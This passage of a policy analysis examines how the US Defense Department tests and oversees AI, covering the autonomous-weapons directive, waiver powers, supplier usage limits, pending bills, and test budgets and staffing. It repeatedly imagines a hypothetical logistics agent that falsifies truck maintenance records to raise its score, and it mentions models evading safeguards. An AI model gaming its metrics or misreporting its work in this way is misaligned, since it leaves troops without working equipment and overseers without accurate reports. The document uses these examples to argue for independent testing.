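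None of these duties sets a maximum error rate. Under the directive, minimizing failure means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." Officials decide what is acceptable, so a secretary who worries more about a rival can accept more errors without breaking the rule.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the group checks the test results, the operators' training and the arrangements for monitoring. Fielding means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and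 experiments, so a unit could try out a new drone swarm in an exercise before the officials had approved it for combat.

Several kinds of weapon need no senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks. If the warship's software labels boats and the crew chooses which to fire on, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous. The Navy must still test the software under realistic conditions, which should include fog if the ship will sail in fog, but no under secretary has to review the results.

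The directive does not cover the truck agent, because the agent is not part of a weapon. It also excludes cyber tools and unarmed vehicles. An agent that falsifies maintenance records could leave an army without working trucks in a war, but this directive would not require anyone to test it.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate testing duties, so a military service would still have to do the testing. But troops could then use the weapon without senior officials first checking that the service had tested it.

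Outsiders know little about how the review works. In an interview before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review (FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). The revision lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help programs through the process, but advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits. In October 2023, officials still would not say which weapons had gone through the review (DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). A short list of approvals could mean that the rule deterred bad proposals, that few weapons needed a review, or that officials interpreted the exemptions broadly.

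Congress has gradually demanded more information, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Since the fiscal year 2024 defense authorization act, the department has had to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act added annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. Under the 2026 act, the department must also notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must be unclassified, though the department can add a classified annex, and must identify the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected length.

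In June 2026 the White House gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. There was no public sign of a new version by early December. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June to ask how the department would limit the risks if a quick rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgment.

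NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." The directive's 2023 text is looser, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A Congressional Research Service analyst whom Basumallik and colleagues quote says this does not require manual control. A person could assess the area and launch a weapon that then operates on its own. The operator may have no chance to correct such a weapon, so its safety depends heavily on earlier testing.

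### Guidance that programs can depart from

For AI outside weapons, the department relies more on principles and guidance. It adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and the one on reliability calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" with testing inside those uses. That works for software with a narrow task, such as sorting boats. It is harder to apply to a general language model, because the same model may summarize supply reports and write code. Testers can check the uses they know about, but staff will find others.

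The Department of Defense assigned CDAO to issue guidance on testing AI in weapons and to develop shared test tools with other offices. Separately, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed procedures for AI-assisted software development that took effect on September 8, 2026 (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). These procedures cover how programmers build software with AI, not whether a model is fit for a military task.

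In October 2026, Congress's auditors reported that the Pentagon was building weapons and other AI projects that officials said did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. The projects the auditors surveyed included systems for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

Congress tried to replace it with something firmer in the fiscal year 2026 act. Section 1533 orders a team led by CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, including performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and compliance with the ethical principles. The depth of an assessment is to depend on the risk of the final use, so the department could examine a model more closely when it helps choose targets than when it drafts emails.

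The framework is not due until June 1, 2027, and the department has until January 1, 2028, to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models, the most capable ones, many times a year. A model that staff began using when the act passed could be out of use before anyone had to assess it.

They also find a gap in the definition of a major system, which requires at least 500 users a year and excludes systems used only for research or testing. A targeting tool for 40 officers could fall below that threshold, while a chatbot for office staff would easily exceed it. Congress also let the department set the standards, so a framework with low pass marks would still satisfy the law.

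The act treats intelligence agencies separately. It calls for policies on testing standards for their common uses of AI, covering safety, performance, trustworthiness and other qualities.

### The Barrier Removal Board

The January 2026 strategy's Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, the rules the department made for itself. The strategy lists testing and certification among its "blockers," so test rules are an intended target. The board cannot waive the operational test that the law requires for a major weapon, but most of the rules on testing AI come from the department.

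The board's waiver power appears to cover Directive 3000.09, including the testing duties that the directive's own waiver clause does not cover. But the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review, and it is unclear which procedure would prevail. If the board waived the directive, the department would presumably have to notify Congress within 30 days. The law requiring this notice covers no other testing rule, so it would not require anyone to tell Congress if the board excused the truck agent from a test that CDAO guidance called for.

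The board can waive testing requirements, but it might use that power mostly to clear duplicate forms and expired approvals. A record of its decisions would show how it uses the power if it listed, for each waiver, the test removed, the reason, the expiry date and any check that replaced the test.

### Taking one language model through the rules

Suppose a company releases a new language model on December 7, 2026. Under the January strategy's 30-day rule, the model should reach users by January 6, 2027. The department wants to use it to draft office documents, run the truck agent, and rank approaching boats for the warship's crew. The times in the table are rough estimates for a well-prepared team.

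| Check | Does it fit in 30 days? | Where the requirement comes from | Can officials waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the supplier is not on the list of banned foreign companies | Yes | Fiscal year 2026 act | The secretary can, case by case, for limited purposes |
| Approve the model's security on a department network | Probably, if it runs on a cloud service that already has approval | Partly law, partly department rules | Only the department's own rules |
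| Run automated questions on accuracy and "objectivity" | Yes | January strategy and guidance | Yes |
| Have specialists try to make the model leak data or ignore orders | A first round does | Mainly guidance | Yes |
| Compare the truck agent's records with the trucks at one depot | A small trial does | AI principles and guidance | Yes |
| Test the boat-ranking software at sea with an ordinary crew, including at night and in fog | Very unlikely | Directive 3000.09 if it is part of a weapon | Not under the directive's waiver clause; the board's power may cover it |
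| Assess the model under the new statutory framework | The framework is not due until June 2027 | Fiscal year 2026 act | No, but the department need not do it yet |

For office drafting, 30 days may be enough, because a clerk can spot and delete a bad paragraph, and a small group can try the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, before everyone else gets it. The 2026 act also created a task force to expand such sandboxes.

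The truck agent needs a different kind of test. Somebody would have to walk around a depot and count working trucks, because even thousands of automated questions about maintenance would not show whether the agent edits records to improve its score. The inspection could be done within the month, but it takes more effort than running a benchmark, and it is one of the checks that officials can waive.

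For the warship, the answer depends on what counts as a weapon. Under the directive, identifying and prioritizing targets are functions of a semi-autonomous weapon when an operator keeps the final decision. If the model runs in separate planning software, a program office might say it is not part of a weapon and skip the sea trial, so an ordinary crew would not try the software in fog before relying on it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favors updating the definitions, because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

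The deadline therefore favors tests that a computer can run overnight, whatever the secretary intended. It leaves less time to test how people use a model when they are tired, or how an agent behaves after weeks at the same task. Repeated releases make this worse, because if a new model arrives every three months and a proper sea trial takes four, the testers will always be reporting on a model the crew no longer uses.

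The department could ease the problem without giving up the 30-day target for office work. It could ask suppliers for early access, so that testing starts before public release, and keep the warship on the old model until the new one passes its tests at sea. But CDAO is responsible both for meeting the deadline and for leading the assessment team, so its staff would have to be willing to report that their own office's rollout should wait.

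### When a waiver protects troops

Slow certification can also cause accidents. Suppose the warship's current software mislabels 4 of every 100 fishing boats in fog, and a replacement mislabels 1. If certification takes six months and the fleet meets 1,000 fishing boats in fog during that time, the delay adds about 30 wrong labels. Keeping the old software would put more fishermen in danger, even though it would look cautious.

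The same reasoning applies to an enemy's weapons. In October 2026 Hegseth issued a directive to speed up the purchase and use of defenses against drones. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version in November targeted approval processes that had historically been lengthy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A base under drone attack may be better off with a jammer that works most of the time than with a better one that is still awaiting approval.

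Congress's auditors, who have often criticized weak testing, also want testing to be more useful to troops. Their December 2025 review found gaps between the department's testing policies and leading practices. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) quotes an official named Oakley, who listed the delivery schedule among troops' needs, along with reliability and the operator's safety. On this view, a test done too late to affect the design is a bad test, even if the testers did everything correctly.

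These are good reasons to waive a duplicate trial, or to let a unit in danger use a weapon while testing continues, but weaker reasons to waive the test that compares the new tool with the old one. The Navy can know that the replacement makes fewer mistakes in fog only if somebody tested both versions in fog. If the testers used clear weather, the new software might do better or much worse in fog, and the 30 wrong labels that the waiver was supposed to prevent could become 100.

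### When the supplier sets the limits

Suppliers can set their own limits through contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A dispute with Anthropic followed, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Pentagon's actions against the company as coercive and unprecedented.

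The department argues that elected and military leaders should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Its official told NOTUS that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." The June memorandum adds a practical reason, the concern that a supplier could disable a system.

Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance even where the law allowed those uses. There is a testing argument for the limit on weapons, since the law may allow a use even though nobody has shown that the model works for it. The company that trained the model may also know its weaknesses better than the buyer does. But the company may be wrong about military needs, and voters cannot remove its executives.

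A supplier's usage limit can keep a model out of an untested use, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it alone, because the supplier has to agree. But the limit produces no evidence about how the model performs, and the department can buy from another supplier. In May the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their models on classified networks "for lawful operational use." Its dispute with Anthropic was still unresolved in October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

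Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reads the June memorandum as an attempt to prevent another conflict like the one with Anthropic. In it, the White House tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, so a supplier that wants to keep a usage limit now risks losing more than one sale. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for test and evaluation, and must report each one in writing to the president's advisers.

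The memorandum's rule against secret changes by suppliers also helps testers. Without it, a company could replace the truck agent's model and leave the army relying on test results for the old one. The same passage bars suppliers from being able to disable a system, so the army needs its own way to stop an agent that misbehaves. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for trained operators to turn off a weapon's functions, but the truck agent is covered only by the memorandum's general requirement that AI be controllable.

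### What Congress has ordered and what it may add

The fiscal year 2026 act has nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its use. In a section on security requirements for contractors, Congress told the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing national security risks. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this with the January strategy, which announced the result of such a comparison in advance. They suggest that Congress will have to press the department to weigh the two properly.

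Section 1535 created an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to prepare the department for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work). The committee must write a policy for evaluating and governing such systems and a strategy that includes technical guardrails to keep humans making the appropriate decisions. It must also assess where adversaries' AI is heading and how to counter it. Congress thus gave the same senior officials responsibility for both rival-state AI and the department's own systems.

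No published work from the committee is known. The department had to set it up by April 1, 2026, but as of June 30 Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that it existed or had met. The law did not require a public announcement, and the committee's report to Congress is not due until January 31, 2027. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so it may have met only three or four times before the report is due. In March Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the department's plans for the committee and suggested areas of focus related to AI competition with China. If other members of Congress don't suggest priorities, his request could tilt the committee toward China's systems.

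In the summer of 2026, Congress worked on proposals for the fiscal year 2027 act. The House bill, H.R. 8800, would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. It would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate bill, S. 4784, is much more detailed. This difference fits the broader pattern that *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes, in which the House is friendlier to industry and the Senate is sometimes more rigid.

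The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 would write the existing senior review of autonomous weapons into law. It would also set criteria for testing and make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy. Operators would need ways to intervene, and systems would have to keep records of how they chose targets. A central repository would record failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The draft would also ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

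The Arms Control Association reports that most of this language came from a Democratic bill, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The senators also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so they did not see stricter testing as a reason to limit its use.

If the Senate text became law, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer treat the senior review as the department's own rule. But the draft does not directly address the deputy secretary's urgent-need waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the waiver would survive. They also suggest that any detailed rules expire after a year or two, so that Congress must revisit them as the technology changes.

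In October, Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill on commercial frontier models, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It would apply to companies that have AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more, among other conditions. These companies would have to describe their security practices, disclose who can access a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), and certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report thefts and other national security incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem was material.

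The information would include past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. Testers could use these reports to decide what to check before a new model reaches the truck agent. But the bill relies on companies to notice and report the behavior, and their reports can't replace independent tests.

Neither the October bill nor any of the 2027 provisions is known to have become law by early December 2026. The October bill's two sponsors support it for different reasons. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were trying to steal American technology and that the bill would help the country keep its AI advantage. Gillibrand warned that the Pentagon was moving to deploy very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place." Senators who worry mainly about China and those who worry mainly about American AI going wrong could therefore vote for the same reporting rule.

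## Tracing the ranking through the defense budget

Testing rules do little good without money for the tests. For fiscal year 2027, the Defense Department asked Congress for more than twice as much money for testing technology as in 2026, but two thirds less for DOT&E, the independent office that judges operational tests. Either figure alone would give a misleading picture of testing. A reader can avoid this by choosing the budget lines first, separating annual from one-time money, and checking for lines that have moved or changed names before calculating shares.

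### Choosing the lines

The Department of War's R-1 table has hundreds of research lines, so anyone who picks lines after seeing the amounts can support almost any conclusion. This example uses five lines that serve many kinds of weapons. Each could be relevant if the Navy wanted to test the warship's boat-sorting software.

DOT&E's account, which has three lines, pays for independent oversight, such as deciding whether a Navy test was realistic enough. Test and Evaluation Science and Technology pays for new ways of testing, which might include a better way to simulate fog. The central test investment program develops shared equipment for test ranges. The Joint Mission Environment Test Capability builds networks that link live and simulated forces, which DOT&E supports because complex tests need sensors and weapons from several services. A small line funds developmental testing in the Office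 of the Secretary of Defense.

| $ million | FY 2025 | FY 2026 | FY 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E's account | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |
| Test and Evaluation Science and Technology | 304.6 | 1,674.1 | 3,834.1 |
| Central test investment | 803.8 | 807.5 | 1,153.8 |
| Joint Mission Environment Test Capability | 192.3 | 439.7 | 234.7 |
| Developmental testing | 36.2 | 37.0 | 35.1 |
| All five | 1,685.6 | 3,294.4 | 5,370.0 |
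| All RDT&E | 143,346.0 | 210,385.0 | 343,688.9 |
| Share of RDT&E, all five | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Share of RDT&E, DOT&E's account | 0.24% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

The 2027 share is 1.6 percent ($5,370.0 million of $343,688.9 million). On this measure, testing keeps pace with a research budget that grows by 63 percent in one year. But all the growth in testing comes from one line, Test and Evaluation Science and Technology, which rises by $2,160 million while the other four entries together fall by $84 million. Without that line, the share drops from 0.8 percent in 2026 to 0.4 percent in 2027.

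The share also depends on which budget lines are counted. Adding the Missile Defense Agency's main test line, which the example leaves out because it serves one kind of weapon, would make the share 2.0 percent in 2026 and 1.9 percent in 2027. These figures all leave out tests that programs pay for from their own budgets, so they are more useful for following changes than for judging whether the department spends enough on testing.

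### Annual money and one-time money

The 2026 column combines annual appropriations with money from the 2025 reconciliation law, so comparing totals can mislead. Annual funding for the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability, for example, would rise 24 percent, from $189.7 million to $234.7 million. The program's total appears to fall by nearly half, from $439.7 million to $234.7 million, because the 2026 amount includes $250 million of reconciliation money.

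The department's 2027 request funds all five testing entries through annual appropriations. This makes their funding more secure than much of the rest of the research request, because $124.9 billion of that request, or 36 percent, depends on Congress passing another reconciliation law. If Congress approved only the annual request, the five entries would make up 2.5 percent of RDT&E, compared with 1.6 percent of annual appropriations in 2026. The flat share in the table is therefore the less favorable of two reasonable calculations.

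Jules Hurst, then the department's acting comptroller, explained this split to reporters in April. He said the mandatory money was for "things that were kind of a one-time plus up" and would give officials more flexibility about when to commit it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Testing may be absent from that part of the request because officials see it as a lasting need, which would suit annual funding, or because it was not among the things they most wanted to increase.

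The reconciliation column in the 2026 total shows planned spending. Almost a year after Congress passed the reconciliation law, the department had committed only half of the funds, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Some of the growth in testing technology that the table shows for 2026 may therefore come later.

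### Whether DOT&E's money disappeared or moved

The fall in DOT&E's account is very uneven.

| $ million | FY 2025 | FY 2026 | FY 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational Test and Evaluation (main line) | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live Fire Test and Evaluation | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Operational Test Activities and Analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | 0 |

Live-fire testing accounts for $97.1 million of the $223.8 million fall between 2026 and 2027. Cutting it could put soldiers in danger but has little to do with AI, so describing the whole two-thirds fall as a cut to AI testing greatly overstates that cut.

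The budget line that disappears may matter more for AI. Officials used it to manage and modernize test policies, processes and methods across the department, according to *Operational Test Activities and Analyses*, a summary by HigherGov, a company that compiles government budget data. That description would cover new methods for testing AI as well as other systems.

Some of the money has probably moved to a new $9.0 million line in the 2027 request, called Live Fire Testing, under the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Its number, 0605131D8Z, differs from that of DOT&E's live-fire line, 0605131OTE, only in the suffix that identifies the office. When a line shrinks, its first seven digits are worth searching for in the rest of the table, because matching digits are much better evidence of a transfer than a similar title.

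Another new line, Weaponeering Code Sustainment, has $23.1 million. Weaponeering means working out which weapons to use against a target and how many. DOT&E has overseen a group that makes tools for this. Those tools supported more than 500 sets of planned strikes in fiscal year 2025, according to DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*. If the new line pays for the same tools, DOT&E has lost money that mostly helped commanders plan attacks. The evidence for this transfer is weaker because it rests only on the similar subject matter.

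The two new lines total $32.1 million. If all of that money came from DOT&E's account, the underlying fall would be 57 percent instead of 67 percent. The other $191.7 million may have disappeared, or it may have moved into a larger line. Test and Evaluation Science and Technology grows by 11 times that amount, so it could have absorbed all of the missing work without the R-1 showing it.

A reader could settle this by comparing DOT&E's 2027 justification book with the one for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and looking for the same projects in both. For each line, the books include an exhibit called an R-2, which describes the projects and explains changes since the previous budget. The R-1 supports only the claim that DOT&E would control two thirds less money. It does not show that the department would do two thirds less operational testing, especially since the military services run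 most of the tests.

Even after a complete transfer, DOT&E might have to persuade another office to pay for a new method of checking whether the truck agent falsifies records. That office could have good reasons to refuse, but it could also be responsible for deploying the agent quickly.

The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2024) forecast $137.8 million for DOT&E's main line in 2027, and the actual request is 26 percent lower. The forecast dates from March 2024, before the change of administration and the 2025 staff cuts. Officials routinely revise forecasts three years ahead, so it gives only a rough idea of what the office might otherwise have received.

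The 2026 request was also much larger. The Department of Defense asked for $318.1 million in annual appropriations for DOT&E's account and another $98 million from reconciliation. The reconciliation money appears to have been for live-fire testing, because HigherGov's *Live Fire Test and Evaluation* lists a request of $206.1 million, exactly $98 million more than Congress then provided in annual appropriations. The department's later plan for the reconciliation funds includes nothing for DOT&E's account.

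Congress, by contrast, gave the account $18 million more in annual appropriations than the department had requested. House appropriators had already questioned the reorganization of DOT&E. In a June 2025 committee report, they wrote of an "increasing need for independent operational test and evaluation," especially in cyber and electromagnetic warfare (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*).

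Readers can trace money that officials move during the year by comparing the starting amounts set in the Department of War's *FY 2026 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) with the quarterly reports of changes. For 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee published guidance with a $15 million threshold for moving research money. That amount is trivial for a billion-dollar drone program but equals about 40 percent of the developmental testing line.

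Readers can also check the enacted amounts against outside records. *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide*, on OpenOMB, a site that publishes the White House budget office's instructions to agencies, lists $35,010.9 million for that account in 2026. This matches the R-1 only after a $238 million reduction that Congress made in another section of the same law, so the law's headline amount is not the correct total.

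### What the extra testing money buys

The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) requested $89.6 million for the Test and Evaluation Science and Technology budget line for 2018 and projected about $102 million by 2022. The 2027 request is 43 times the 2018 one. If most of that growth were for AI, it would be strong evidence against the claim that the department neglects AI testing.

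Judging by the older documents, another likely use is testing weapons that fly at several times the speed of sound, which takes expensive special wind tunnels, sensors and tracking equipment. The first project in the 2017 exhibit, High Speed Systems Test, received $34.6 million of the line's $89.3 million in 2016. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023) gives the program broader aims, including moving new technology from laboratories to testers and using industry's advances in simulation and networking. Some of this, especially the simulation, would help with AI.

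The R-1 gives only a total for the line, $3,834.1 million, and doesn't show how much of it is for AI, hypersonic weapons or anything else. Even a small share would matter, since three percent would be $115 million, slightly more than DOT&E's entire account. A department that spent that much on AI testing tools could reasonably say it was taking AI failures seriously.

Engineers can use a good fog simulator to find out that the software labels a fishing boat as an attack craft, but someone still has to decide whether one such mistake in a hundred is acceptable, and to tell Congress if the Navy disagrees. The request provides much more money for equipment and much less for DOT&E, whose job is to make such judgments independently.

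### When a new name looks like a cut

In 2025 the R-1 had three research lines with CDAO, the department's AI office, in their titles, totaling $349.5 million. By 2026 only one still had money, $14.1 million, and the 2027 request for it is $11.2 million. Someone who searched only for the office's name might conclude that the Pentagon had cut spending on its AI office by 97 percent during a campaign to adopt AI as fast as possible.

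| $ million | FY 2025 | FY 2026 | FY 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines with CDAO in the title | 349.5 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| Alpha-1 Development Activities | 48.5 | 645.9 | 1,469.8 |
| Both together | 398.1 | 659.9 | 1,481.0 |

Alpha-1 Development Activities, listed directly below CDAO's remaining line, grew from $48.5 million to $645.9 million in the year that CDAO's lines collapsed. Most likely, AI work moved from CDAO's lines to Alpha-1. If so, spending on that work nearly quadrupled in two years. The R-1 doesn't show whether the money moved, so this too needs checking in the justification books. About $500 million of Alpha-1's 2027 amount, or a third, is mandatory money that may never arrive.

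The Army's budget lines could mislead in the same way. In 2026 it had three with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their titles, worth $68.2 million. The 2027 request includes no money for them. The Army is probably still researching AI, but as part of programs for drones, vehicles or missiles. If so, AI research has become harder to find in the budget, and so has any work on making the AI reliable.

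Budget lines for testing also change names. The Space Force's main line for investing in test equipment falls from $196 million in 2026 to $65.7 million in the 2027 request, a drop of two thirds, like the one in DOT&E's account. But a new line, Operational Test & Training Infrastructure, has $265.2 million. If it replaces the old one, funding has gone up, although part of the money is now for training. DOT&E's account has no obvious replacement of this size, so its fall is harder to explain as a renaming.

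### Money for autonomous warfare

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and other autonomous systems, had $225.9 million in 2026. The department requested $54.6 billion for it in 2027, about 242 times as much. That is 16 percent of the department's research request and 41 percent of the request's growth since 2026. It is also 486 times what the department requested for DOT&E.

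That comparison is correct but easy to misuse, because 98 percent of the group's money ($53,599.7 million) depends on another reconciliation law. The remaining $1 billion is in the annual request. If we count only annual money for 2027, the ratio of the group's funding to DOT&E's falls from 486 to about 9. In 2026, DOT&E had more money than the group.

The annual figures are a safer basis for a conclusion than the mandatory request, and they still show a clear change. Even without another reconciliation law, the annual request would more than quadruple the group's funding and cut DOT&E's account by two thirds. The mandatory request is good evidence of what the department would like to buy, but a proposal that large may also be a starting point for negotiation.

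The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $350 billion mandatory request into eight sections. The two largest are for the defense industry, at $113.1 billion, and Next Generation Technology and Autonomy, at $102.5 billion. No section is named for testing or assurance, though some programs include testing. Officials promise "rigorous, realistic testing and evaluation" of the Golden Dome missile defense system, and part of a $500 million request for new explosives and propellants would modernize testing.

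The autonomous warfare money could also fund testing. One percent of the group's request would be $546 million, nearly five times DOT&E's account. Drone developers learn a lot from trials, and they learn more when they can afford to crash more aircraft. But the group's testers would work for the program they were judging. The group would also need more outside checking as it grew, since DOT&E's workload depends partly on how many new weapons the department develops.

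Providing this money through reconciliation would also affect oversight. The armed services committees, rather than the appropriations committees, write the defense part of a reconciliation law. If Congress provided $53.6 billion for autonomous weapons with as little explanation as it gave in 2025, outsiders would struggle to learn how much the department had set aside for testing them.

The department also requested $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure, slightly more than it requested for Test and Evaluation Science and Technology. Comparing the two reveals little about priorities, because computing centers can run tests as well as train and operate models. Truck maintenance software may also use the same computers as a program for choosing targets. Adding the $4.2 billion to the other AI figures risks double counting unless the budget documents show that the figures don't overlap.

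### Looking for AI assurance by name

None of the defense-wide lines in the R-1 has AI assurance in its title. The largest results in a search for "assurance" or "assured" are two lines called Trusted & Assured Microelectronics, which concern computer chips. Their combined funding falls from $682 million in 2026 to $207.9 million in the 2027 request. A reader who relied on titles alone could mistake this 70 percent drop for a cut in funding for checking AI models.

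The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk military research, but its budget lines are too broad to show how the two risks are ranked. Its request rises to $5,039.4 million, from $4,788.5 million in 2026. Until 2025 one line was called "Information & Communications Technology," which gave some indication of the subject. The newer titles include "Warfighting Performance" and "Access and Awareness," and the largest line, at $1,624.5 million, is "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics." Any of these could include a project on making AI predictable or one on using AI to attack a rival's networks.

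Because the titles changed, a reader also cannot follow a subject across 2025 and 2026 in the R-1 alone. They would have to find each project in the justification books and read its stated purpose to tell which risks it addresses. For example, a project to keep a drone working when an enemy jams its signals addresses rival-state AI risk as well as accidents. A project to detect when an agent pursues the wrong goal addresses misalignment, even if officials file it under logistics.

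CDAO's work presents the same difficulty. Some of the money for its shared testing tools may be in the Alpha-1 line. If so, the tools share a budget line with the systems they are meant to test, and a manager short of money could reduce testing without changing any amount in the R-1.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered an AI test range two months after the department published the R-1, so the request could not have included a line created in response. Congress could add the money to the 2027 bills, or the department could ask for it in the 2028 request. The 2028 request would show whether officials were prepared to fund the assurance duties the president gave them.

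### What Congress had done by December 2026

Congress had not approved the 2027 defense budget when the fiscal year began on October 1. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the House committee approved its authorization bill on June 4. The Senate committee finished its draft six days later. By August, three of the four main committees had acted, according to McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). The September update of the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) listed neither an authorization act nor an appropriations act.

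The House authorization bill includes a section on DOT&E's deputy directors and another on a test data repository and regional test hubs, according to the text published by Bill Sponsor. The repository would address a problem GAO identified after the reorganization, DOT&E's reliance on a contractor to manage its digital test data. The Senate bill would withhold some money for portable test instruments until the department reports on a common design for testing unmanned vessels. That could delay useful equipment, or it could prevent the services from buying instruments that don't work together.

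The Senate Appropriations Committee was the last of the four to act. A draft of its bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated November 15. In the accompanying statement, the committee criticized the department for putting core needs into one-time mandatory requests and argued that lasting progress would not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone." Representative Ken Calvert, who leads the House defense appropriations subcommittee, had made a similar complaint in April.

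The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, proposes annual funding for nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as mandatory money. Of this, $9.4 billion is for Golden Dome. The summary also lists $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, most or all of which seems to come from the same $69 billion. That would leave about $19 billion for everything else, so the committee could not have moved the whole $53.6 billion for autonomous warfare into the annual budget. Senators from both parties support drones, but the bill emphasizes missiles and interceptors, which the war with Iran had shown to be in short supply.

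Congress is not known to have passed a 2027 defense appropriations act or a second reconciliation law by early December, so the $112.4 million for DOT&E and the $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare were still proposals. When an appropriations act is late, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily extends the previous year's annual funding. DOT&E could then normally keep spending at close to its 2026 rate, which is three times the requested level. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would have no annual funding to extend, because all of its 2026 money came from reconciliation.

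## Counting the people who do independent testing and oversight

DOT&E's funding barely changed between fiscal years 2025 and 2026, but between May 2025 and January 2026 the department cut the office's authorized civilian positions from 126 to 45. The funding also pays for test programs and tools, so the total is a poor measure of how many people are available to check the Navy's claims about a weapon. Staffing records are better evidence, and ranks and reporting lines help show whether those people can safely disagree with the Navy.

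### What an action officer does

Action officers at DOT&E assess particular weapon programs. An officer assigned to the warship's boat-sorting software would start with the Navy's test plan. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office checks whether a plan includes realistic missions and threats, equipment like the version going into production, properly checked simulations, and enough money for the tests. If the Navy planned to sail only in clear weather, the action officer could advise the director to reject the plan or to approve it on condition that the ship also sail in fog. DOT&E often approves plans with conditions, and too narrow a range of operating environments is a common reason.

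The action officer may then watch the trial and help write the assessment that goes to the defense secretary and Congress. In fiscal 2025 the office approved 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies. It rejected one of each because the programs lacked the resources to check simulations the assessment would rely on.

The service testers who run most of these trials work separately from the engineers who build the weapon, but both groups belong to a service that wants the weapon. People who judge their own system also tend to repeat their own assumptions. A team that didn't consider fog when it trained the ship's software may not test for it either.

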